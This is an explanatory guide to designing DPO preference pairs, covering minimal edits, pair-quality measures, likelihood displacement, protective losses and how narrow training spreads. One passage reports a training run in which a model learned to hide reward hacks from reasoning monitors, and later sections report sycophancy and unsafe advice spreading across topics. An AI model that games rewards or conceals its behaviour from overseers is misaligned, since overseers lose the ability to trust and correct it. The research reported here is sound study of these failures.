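In general preference data, pairs with an obvious difference in quality tend to work better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided a public dataset into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. The pairs with large gaps gave faster training, larger margins and better final models. The faster training is weak evidence because a surface cue can also cause it, but the better final models are stronger evidence. Some of the difference probably comes from wrong labels, because the language model that rated the responses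 is more likely to misjudge a close pair. Wrong labels are less of a problem for a custom behaviour with a clear specification. For example, two questions may be almost equally helpful in general, but if the specification requires naming the customer's plans, it is easy to check which question does so.

### Minimal edits

Making the chosen response a minimal edit of the rejected one removes most accidental differences between them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach as CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The model being trained writes the rejected response, and a stronger model revises it to produce the chosen one. The rejected response is therefore the model's default answer, but most of its good qualities also appear in the revision, so they cancel out in the comparison.

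Researchers built four datasets for Llama 3 8B Instruct from the same 32,000 prompts and measured how many of the distinct tokens in each pair appeared in both responses.

| How the pairs were made | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer | 43% |
| A judge picks between two of the model's own answers | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer, which always wins | 24% |
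| A judge picks between answers from other models | 18% |

The revised pairs gave the best results. Together with a modified loss, they improved the model by 7.65% on a hard general benchmark and closed 45% of its gap to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote every chosen response in the third dataset, so a stronger author cannot fully explain the gain. The overlap figures also show that two ordinary samples from the same model are almost as similar as an answer and its revision.

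Even a "minimal" revision can change several things, however. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' example, the original answer says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three. But the revision also adds a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and drops the question that ended the original. The researchers had asked the reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, which allows all three changes. For the subscription assistant, revisions that drop questions would train against the target behaviour. A developer should instead tell the reviser to make one specified change and leave everything else as it is.

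A developer can also make the rejected response by adding a fault to the chosen one. In the table's example, the fault is a premature cancellation after the question. The two responses share their first eight words and differ only in what follows. The pair therefore teaches the assistant to stop and wait for a reply, but not whether to ask, because both responses ask.

That precision is useful when the behaviour is part of a longer answer, such as naming a refund date, or for correcting one remaining fault in a behaviour the model has mostly learned. It is poorly suited to introducing a new behaviour. The training signal is also weak when only a few tokens differ, and nearly identical pairs can make the chosen response itself less likely, as the next section explains.

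### A measure of pair quality

Huang and Goyal combine the two aims, a large intended difference and a small total difference, in one number. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) for a pair is

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

where *r<sub>Δ</sub>* is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance *e<sub>Δ</sub>* is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The last quantity, *p<sub>Δ</sub>*, is the absolute difference between the two log-probabilities under the reference model. In their data the average reward margins are only a few hundredths, where the numerator is close to *r<sub>Δ</sub>*/4, so the measure is in effect reward margin divided by distance. Halving the distance roughly doubles the score.

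They trained Llama 2 7B on five datasets with the same prompts. The win rates below are against GPT-4 and are corrected for response length. The original model scored 12.6%.

| Source of the two responses | How the chosen one was picked | DCRM (scaled) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the model being trained | Reward model | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reward model | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Reward model | 1.59 | 15.5% |
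| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The order is the same in both columns. The comparison is slightly uneven because each single-model pair was the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed pairs had one sample from each model. The order also did not hold for Llama 3.2 1B, which did slightly better with Gemma's pairs (24.6%) than with its own (22.8%), although its own had more than twice the DCRM. Across all runs, DCRM had a moderate correlation with improvement (0.59), which was stronger than the correlation for reward margin (0.43), edit distance (−0.51) or probability difference (−0.55) alone.

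Huang and Goyal then chose the pair with the highest DCRM from five responses to each prompt, instead of the pair with the largest reward margin. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8% when trained on its own responses and from 19.4% to 21.7% when trained on Mistral's. Llama 2's win rate stayed at 22.4% when trained on its own responses, possibly because they were so alike that any choice gave similar pairs.

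Their most useful result for minimal pairs is that similarity alone helped little. When they dropped the reward margin from their measure and picked the most similar responses, Llama 2's win rate was 14.8%, not far above the untrained model's. Similarity helps only when the pair still contains the difference the developer wants.

A developer training a custom behaviour would have to replace the reward model, which scores general quality and might well rate a direct answer above a clarifying question. A judge that scores the target behaviour could supply *r<sub>Δ</sub>* instead. Even then, DCRM is safer for choosing among rejected responses of one kind than for choosing between kinds. If the judge penalised the premature cancellation heavily, the minimal edit in the table would get a very high DCRM score, but the assistant would never learn to ask from a dataset of such pairs.

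### Near misses

A near miss is a rejected response whose behaviour almost satisfies the specification. Unlike a minimal edit, it may be worded quite differently from the chosen response. For the subscription assistant, asking three questions in one message or asking "Could you tell me more?" would be a near miss. The model can learn from these examples which parts of a question matter. It can't learn this from a default response that answers directly, because that response violates the whole specification at once.

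Near misses shouldn't make up the whole dataset. Both responses in the pair contain a question, so the pair does little to train the model to ask more often, and the many rejected questions may even make it ask less. Near misses also take a lot of work to produce, because the developer has to write an instruction for each rule the response should break, then check that the response breaks only that rule.

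*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) addresses the same problem in mathematical reasoning by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. For each of 450 problems, a model wrote eight solutions, each using a different strategy, such as working backwards. The first training stage used 3,150 pairs, with the best solution chosen over each of the seven others. The second used 2,680 pairs of solutions that followed the same strategy, with the better-executed one chosen. Across seven models, the share of problems on which the model picked the right strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%, and accuracy on the mathematics tests rose by up to 6.6 points. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the separation contributed.

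Here the strategy is whether to ask or answer, and the execution is how the question is worded. A developer could first train on pairs where a question is chosen over the default answer, then on pairs where a good question is chosen over one that falls just short. Mohsin and colleagues also advise against pairing a bad strategy carried out well with a good strategy carried out badly, because either label rewards something unwanted. If a courteous, well-written guess is paired with a clumsy question, for example, it is better to rewrite the question before using the pair. Pairs that rank two bad strategies waste training, because the model doesn't need to learn which is better.

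For the second stage, they mixed pairs of varying difficulty instead of using only close pairs. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, 45% of pairs had a gap of at least 0.30, 30% had a gap between 0.15 and 0.30, and 25% had a smaller one. This mix is a sensible starting point, though they do not show that it is the best one.

To test whether hard rejected responses are worth the effort, a developer needs to compare training runs that differ only in their rejected responses. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) comes close to this in mathematics, comparing random wrong answers with ones that a checking program selected as hard. Both sets come from the same pool of candidates, and the training steps, batch size and learning rate are identical. But the hard pairs also get individual weights, so a difference between the two models could come from the weights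 instead of the selection.

### Answers from a weaker model

Taking rejected responses from a weaker model is cheap and needs no judge. The Qwen experiments described earlier show that it can improve general quality. For training a specific behaviour, though, the weaker model's faults are mostly irrelevant. In the table, the weaker model overlooks the account record and gives generic instructions. The assistant being trained may never make that mistake. Its actual mistake is guessing, which the pair doesn't show.

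The fixed label also introduces the style confound described earlier, and this arrangement did worst in Huang and Goyal's comparison. The sample pair in Together AI's guide has a similar flaw, though its rejected response isn't presented as a weaker model's work. The chosen response describes the rise of Rome in several sentences with dates, while the rejected response is one short sentence. A dataset of such pairs would teach a model to write longer answers at least as much as more accurate ones. Weaker models' answers are therefore best used as rejected responses when the goal is to improve general quality, or when the weaker model makes exactly the mistake the developer wants to remove.

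### Observed failures

An observed failure is a response that the model gave and someone found to be wrong. It is on-policy, at least when it comes from the current version of the model. Because the developer has selected it, the averaging argument about default answers does not apply. It also shows that the problem exists. The difficulty is finding enough of these failures. If the assistant guesses wrongly in 2% of conversations, a reviewer has to read about 50 conversations to find each one.

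In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced failures by sampling instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model judges whether the last action of an agent operating a phone was a valid step towards its goal. They sampled several judgements of the same action from the model and used correct ones as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. The final model was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original. The model also went through SFT, training on a larger model's answers, and reinforcement learning before DPO, so DPO's share of the gain is unclear.

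Each response also contained a written rationale, which did not affect its label. A response with a correct verdict but faulty reasoning could therefore become a chosen response. The same can happen whenever a developer labels a long answer by one property, which is a reason to check the rest of the chosen response before using it.

The rejected responses should also include opposite kinds of error. On the same task, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 95.1% of invalid steps but accepted only 51.4% of valid ones. Training a model only on pairs made from invalid steps it wrongly accepted would push it towards the same imbalance. For the subscription assistant, the developer should collect both needless questions and wrong guesses.

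### Rejecting the mention instead of the behaviour

The observed failure in the table, "I'll assume you mean Video. It's now cancelled", is wrong because the assistant acts on a guess, but its most noticeable phrase is "I'll assume". If most rejected responses contain that phrase and no chosen response does, the model can reduce the loss by dropping it. The assistant would then cancel the Video plan without telling the customer that it had guessed, which is worse than the original failure.

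Google saw something similar in reinforcement learning. Models in training sometimes reward hack, which means they get a high score through a shortcut that does not do the task as intended. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The analysis is from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

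| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone looking only at the terms would have concluded that the model was hacking less. But if the features in the second row track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence.

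The parallel with DPO is imperfect because reinforcement learning rewards any new response that scores well, including kinds nobody anticipated, while DPO compares only the responses in the data. But the pairs can contain the same unwanted pattern from the start. The risk is greatest when a developer finds failures by searching logs for telltale phrases, because every failure found this way contains one of those phrases.

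To avoid this, the developer can make sure the phrase does not predict the label. Some rejected responses should guess silently ("Your Video plan is now cancelled"). Some chosen responses on control prompts should state a harmless assumption, as in "I'll assume you want something short, so try this film." Together AI also accepts preference pairs that include the model's reasoning, so both responses can contain the same admission. The reasoning in each could begin "The customer didn't say which plan", with the chosen one continuing "so I'll ask" and the rejected one "so I'll pick Video". Because the admission appears in both, the model learns from the difference in the decisions that follow it.

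The test has to follow the same principle. A judge that looks for "I'll assume" would report success for an assistant that had only learned to stop stating its assumptions, so the developer should count how often the assistant cancels a plan before the customer has said which one to cancel.

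## When training makes the chosen response less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to write the chosen response. In the worked pair from the first section, with β at 0.1, the chosen response started at a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one at −40. If they fall to −55 and −58, the margin is 0.1 × (−5 − (−18)) = 1.3 and the loss is 0.241. The pair reached the same margin and loss in the first section, where the chosen response rose to −45. Researchers call the fall in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

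A fall in the chosen response's probability matters because similar responses depend on the same weights and may become less likely too. Losing the exact wording of one response would not matter in itself, because its probability is already almost zero (e<sup>−50</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>). But if one clarifying question becomes less likely, other ways of asking may also become rarer. The problem is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses.

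### How the chosen response falls

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what a single training step does to each response. Let *g<sub>c</sub>* and *g<sub>r</sub>* be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise each one fastest. In terms of log-probabilities, a small step of size η on one pair has approximately these effects:

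$$\text{chosen: } \eta\beta w\,\bigl(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\bigr)\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } \eta\beta w\,\bigl(g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2\bigr)$$

Here *w* is the weight on the pair, which starts at 0.5. The first effect minus the second is ηβ*w*‖*g<sub>c</sub>* − *g<sub>r</sub>*‖². This is positive unless the two gradients are equal, so the margin grows even when the chosen response becomes less likely. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever *g<sub>c</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>* is larger than ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖², which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. Making the rejected response less likely then lowers the chosen response's probability by more than the direct update raises it.

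Shared words are one source of this overlap. Words that appear in both responses after the first difference don't fully cancel out of the loss. Training raises their probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two updates interfere because they change the same weights.

The other source is similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Before predicting each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It scores every possible next token by taking the dot product of this embedding with that token's vector. The probabilities of two responses with similar hidden embeddings therefore tend to rise and fall together, even if the responses have few words in common.

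Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave likelihood displacement its name and turned this reasoning into a measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Bigl\langle \sum_{k}h_{c,k},\ \sum_{k'}h_{r,k'}\Bigr\rangle-\Bigl\|\sum_{k}h_{c,k}\Bigr\|^2$$

*h<sub>c,k</sub>* is the hidden embedding just before the *k*th token of the chosen response, *h<sub>r,k′</sub>* is the same for the rejected response, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The two terms are simplified versions of *g<sub>c</sub>* · *g<sub>r</sub>* and ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖² for the model's final layer, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

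To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked a general preference dataset by CHES and trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a set's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as the warning sign, did not predict these changes. The experiments also showed that the drop does not require other previously proposed causes, including a small model, a large dataset and SFT before DPO.

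The CHES score depends heavily on response length, because nearly all hidden embeddings have positive dot products with each other. Suppose the average embeddings of a 10-token question and a 30-token answer each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. If the question is the chosen response, CHES is 10 × 30 × 0.8 − 10² = 140. If the answer is the chosen response, CHES is 10 × 30 × 0.8 − 30² = −660. Training a subscription assistant to prefer short questions to long answers is therefore riskier than training it to prefer the long answers. A length-normalised version of the score, which uses average embeddings instead of sums, gives −0.2 in both cases.

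Conflicting labels can also make a chosen response less likely. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability only if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model currently implies. Before training, the implied chance of winning each comparison is 50%, so if a response loses most of its pairs, its probability will start to fall, even though it is the chosen response in some of them.

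### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues first studied the simplest case, training a model on a single prompt, a yes-or-no question that it answers with one token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
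| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |

The first row is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other rows, some probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Probability rises most for tokens whose vectors line up best with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, which the subtraction largely removes. The resulting vector may have little to do with "No" and can even point towards "Yes".

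But the reversals were mostly temporary. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained about 40 percentage points after 5 training steps, but by step 100, "no" and "No" with a space in front had gained the most. In the Llama runs with "Sure" as the chosen token, "Sure" had gained the most by the end. A developer who stopped training early could still have ended up with a model that gave the wrong answer.

Jian, Yang and colleagues propose that the probability goes instead to the response that was already most likely. They asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones, leaving its most likely response out of the data. That response still became more likely. The five correct responses did too, so the experiment shows where the probability lost by rejected responses can go, but not what happens when a chosen response loses probability. For a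 custom behaviour, the most likely response is usually the old default, so training against one version of that default could make another version more likely.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the most serious case in their work, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in a safety benchmark and preferred refusals to compliance. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

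After one pass of DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell similarly on new prompts. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the drop.

Two refusals usually differ in wording but share the decision to refuse, so training on the pair does not directly teach the model to keep refusing. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant responses. Probability therefore does not always move to the opposite behaviour, and the direction of the shift is hard to predict from the pairs.

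They then compared several remedies. The log-probability changes in this table are averages for chosen responses in the training data.

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on all pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
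| DPO on human-labelled pairs, one refusal and one compliant response each | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering improved the behaviour more than the SFT term did, although the SFT term better preserved the probability of the exact chosen responses. With filtering, those responses still became less likely, but their probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless.

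Filtering to 5% of the pairs would leave only about 18 of roughly 370. With one pass in batches of 32, that is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full data. This shorter training could explain part of the difference from ordinary DPO, but not why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals began to fall when more were kept. The human-labelled run used a lower learning rate, so its advantage may not come entirely from the clearer contrast.

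Most filtered-out pairs had two responses of the same kind. A developer can remove these by checking each response against the specification, without computing embeddings. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) filters safety data in a similar way, keeping a pair only if the two responses' risk scores differ by at least a set amount and the chosen response is itself safe.

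### Losses that protect the chosen response

Other remedies keep the data and change the loss. Each uses the log-ratios *r̂<sub>c</sub>* and *r̂<sub>r</sub>*, already multiplied by β.

- **An added likelihood term** is the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α and added to the DPO loss.
- **DPO-Positive** subtracts λ · max(0, −*r̂<sub>c</sub>*) from the margin. The penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model.
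- **Anchored preference optimisation (APO)** scores each response separately. Its "zero" version, with the loss −σ(*r̂<sub>c</sub>*) + σ(*r̂<sub>r</sub>*), pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Its "down" version pushes both down, the rejected one further.
- **Bounded-DPO** limits how much suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss, using the mixture described in the previous section.

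The next table applies them to the worked pair. The log-probabilities end at −45 and −48 in the middle column, and at −55 and −58 in the last column. The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Loss | Before training | Chosen rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 0.1 | 5.693 | 4.741 | 5.741 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.241 | 1.463 |
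| APO-zero | 0 | −0.312 | −0.236 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.931 |

Only DPO gives both outcomes the same loss. Under APO-zero, the second outcome's loss is higher than the first's but still lower than before training. Under the other three, the second outcome's loss is higher than before training.

Cho and colleagues, who proposed Bounded-DPO, compared three of these losses with DPO on small and medium Qwen 2.5 models. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

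| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but by small margins. IFEval has 541 items, so a score around 25 has a standard error of nearly two points, and Cho and colleagues ran each setting only once. The table is therefore weak evidence that keeping the chosen response from becoming less likely improves general ability, and none of the tests measured a custom behaviour.

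The likelihood term is the simplest change, but its strength is hard to set. Its gradient always pushes the chosen response up with strength α, while the DPO loss does so with a strength of at most β. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, the added term is at least ten times stronger, and it keeps pushing after the model has learned the pair. When Cho and colleagues trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, this constant push drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference. Razin and colleagues had to tune α separately for each model, and settled on 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

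DPO-Positive has the opposite weakness. Its penalty disappears once the chosen response is back at its original probability, and the model can then keep lowering the loss by suppressing the rejected response. In a toy example with four possible responses per prompt, DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but in one case barely raised it, and some responses outside the data gained probability instead. Bounded-DPO gives a firmer guarantee for a single pair. As long as the loss keeps falling, an equal mixture prevents the chosen response from losing more than half its original probability. This guarantee no longer strictly applies when many pairs share the same weights.

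D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested APO on the four datasets whose overlap the previous section compared. The table shows how much Llama 3 8B Instruct's score changed on a hard general benchmark, using the best of 18 checkpoints.

| How the pairs were made | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| A judge picks between two of the model's own answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
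| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer, which always wins | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |
| A judge picks between answers from other models | +1.10 | +2.70 for APO-down, +0.80 for APO-zero | see left |

On the last dataset, APO-down gained 2.70 points and APO-zero gained 0.80. Most of its chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama, so making them more likely was a poor aim. On the revised pairs, where the chosen responses were better than the model's own, APO-zero was far ahead and APO-down made the model worse. APO-zero is therefore the better choice for a developer who trusts the chosen responses. The size of its lead is uncertain, because on a later edition of the same benchmark APO-zero gained 5.95 points on the revised pairs and DPO gained 5.05.

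Provider guides recommend running SFT first as the remedy, but the evidence that it prevents displacement is poor. In Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments, the chosen token's probability fell with or without a light round of SFT, and in four of six comparisons it fell further with SFT. SFT can still help in other ways. Arif and colleagues, who trained a prefix of 50 artificial tokens instead of the whole model, report that DPO alone made responses safer but worse written. SFT alone kept responses fluent but improved safety only to a limited extent, and SFT followed by DPO made them safer while keeping them fluent.

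### Training on single tokens to remove overused phrases

A pair can be even smaller than a minimal edit. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove phrases that language models overuse, such as the name "Elara", which appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. When a banned phrase appears as the model writes, the paper's software goes back to the phrase's first token. That token becomes the rejected response, and other plausible tokens at the same point become the chosen ones. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Nadia" and "Freya".

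Paech and colleagues' training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It raises the logits of the chosen tokens above that of the rejected token and stops once they lead by a set margin. It also penalises changes to all logits, lightly for the tokens in the pair and strongly for the rest of the vocabulary. They trained Gemma with FTPO and with DPO on the same pairs. A language model judged the writing, and the diversity score measures variety of vocabulary.

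| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Diversity | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 47.5 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 36.6 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 26.9 |

With 8,000 phrases, the two methods removed about the same share, but only DPO seriously damaged the writing. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced the damage but also weakened suppression. The comparison somewhat favours FTPO, which learns from several chosen tokens at once where DPO uses one. Training also continued until both methods ranked 85% of pairs correctly, although DPO's writing began to deteriorate sharply at about 40%.

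Paech and colleagues blame the damage on logits drifting without limit, and they did not measure likelihood displacement in the DPO runs. One of their tests suggests that pushing the rejected response down too far can do damage even when the chosen response is kept from falling. When they effectively removed FTPO's stopping point, the chosen tokens' logits still rose, by 1.48 on average, but the rejected ones fell by 7.02 and writing quality collapsed to 19.6.

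### Which differences are safe to isolate

For a minimal pair, the type of difference matters more than the number of changed words. "Which plan should I cancel?" and "I'll cancel your Music plan" differ in the target behaviour, like a refusal and a compliant response. The previous section's pairs with the premature cancellation and the three-part question are riskier because both responses ask something, just as both responses in most of the refusal pairs refused. Displacement is therefore another reason to mix such pairs with pairs whose rejected response answers directly, although none of these studies tested this on clarifying questions.

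The harm also depends on how many other responses are acceptable. If a pair teaches a warm tone, the probability lost by one warm reply can go to many other warm replies, but if it corrects a refund date, nearly every other date is wrong. Razin and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost any displacement does harm. An added likelihood term is most useful for pairs with few acceptable responses.

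The mirrored control pairs recommended earlier can also limit how much training raises the probability of the chosen response. The rejected response in a control pair is the same question that is chosen in the trigger pair, and the two requests are very similar. In Razin and colleagues' formula for single-token responses, the control pair's downward effect on the question's probability offsets part of the trigger pair's upward effect, and the offset grows as the model's representations of the two requests become more alike. Mirrored pairs are still worth using, but if the probability of the chosen responses stops rising, adding trigger and control requests that differ more clearly may help the model distinguish them.

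### What to log during training

The margin and the accuracy only compare the chosen response with the rejected one, so they don't show displacement, and a large margin can accompany worse results. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a safety dataset in half by how much the model's dependence on the prompt differed between the two responses. The half with the larger imbalance produced larger margins during training, but Mistral 7B did worse after training on it, by 1.28 points on one safety test and 4 on another.

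Developers should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, for both training and held-out pairs. Under DPO, the chosen curve often rises at first and then falls. Jian, Yang and colleagues saw this in a small Qwen model, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a similar pattern on all four of their datasets. In the vision-language model studied in *ACPO* (2026), the marked decline began after step 1,000. Developers who save checkpoints regularly can go back to one from before the decline.

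A falling curve is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that training has failed. The filtered refusal data improved the behaviour even though the chosen responses became less likely. To see where the probability is going, the developer can track a few fixed responses that are not in the training data. For the subscription assistant, these could be a reworded version of the chosen question, the old default answer and a cancellation of the wrong plan. If the chosen question becomes less likely while the reworded one becomes more likely, the displacement is probably harmless. If the default answer becomes more likely, training is strengthening the habit it was meant to remove. The developer can then sample responses to trigger prompts at each checkpoint to see whether the assistant asks less often.

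## How narrow training data changes general conduct

Preference pairs usually cover a small part of what a model does, but training on them changes weights that the model uses for everything else. The unintended results take three forms, which the table illustrates with the exuberant support agent from OpenAI's demonstration.

| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The behaviour leaks to control prompts | The agent puts emojis in a formal notice about a data breach |
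| Related traits change with it | The agent starts agreeing with customers who are wrong |
| Unrelated abilities or values change | The agent gets worse at arithmetic or gives dangerous advice |

A test for one outcome can easily miss another. For example, the warm models described below scored as well as before on general knowledge tests but made more mistakes in conversation.

### Spread to other topics and tasks

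Leakage was rare in Szablewski and colleagues' models, whose training data consisted mostly of unrelated pairs. It is much more common when all the training data come from one domain. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train five models either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Each model learned the behaviour on one topic, such as medicine, and the researchers then measured how often it appeared on other topics.

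Across many training runs, the rate on the training topic, *p*<sub>in</sub>, predicted the rate on another topic, *p*<sub>out</sub>:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The intercept *a* and slope *b* depend on the two topics. With invented values of *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on about 31% of questions on the other topic, and a model that does so on 90% of medical questions would do so on about 70% of the others.

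For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal, while unsafe advice usually spread less. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along the same line, so these settings reduced the spread only by making the model learn less. The line also predicted results for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

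Like many custom behaviours, sycophancy is a manner that can appear in almost any reply. A tone of voice trained on billing questions would probably spread just as fully to technical ones, though this is an extrapolation from one trait and from SFT.

The type of task affects how far harmful behaviour spreads more than the topic does. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on harmful responses for one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested it on every combination. Harmful responses carried over readily to other topics but less readily to other tasks, although advice and tutoring affected each other strongly. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks directly.

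If clarifying questions spread in the same way, a subscription assistant trained on cancellations would be more likely to ask needless questions when handling refunds than when summarising a customer's history. How often a behaviour appears also depends on how easily the prompt allows it. In the grid experiments, models gave more harmful answers to open-ended prompts where such an answer was plausible, even within one topic and task.

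### What changed in eleven trained personas

Maiya and colleagues trained eleven personas into Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using DPO followed by SFT on the models' own introspective writing, and then looked for broader changes. They tested the models' preferences among about 150 one-word traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive". In each trial, a system prompt named two random traits and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed.

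Maiya and colleagues calculated Elo scores from 25,000 answers. When the model chooses one trait over another, the chosen trait gains points and the other loses them. They call the results "revealed preferences" because the scores come from the model's choices. Asking a model to describe its own personality is less informative, since earlier studies found only a weak relation between such descriptions and how people perceive the model.

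Training raised the scores of traits the constitutions described and lowered the scores of their opposites, which the constitutions did not describe. The loving persona and the one devoted to human flourishing both became less arrogant. They also differed in sensible ways, with the loving persona gentler and more contemplative and the flourishing one more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. The malicious persona became more argumentative and less remorseful.

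Some of this suppression is built into the measure, because any Elo points one trait gains must come from others. But Elo scoring doesn't determine which traits fall, so the fact that opposites fell most suggests that the models learned a general character. The same model wrote the chosen responses and judged the test, which Maiya and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias.

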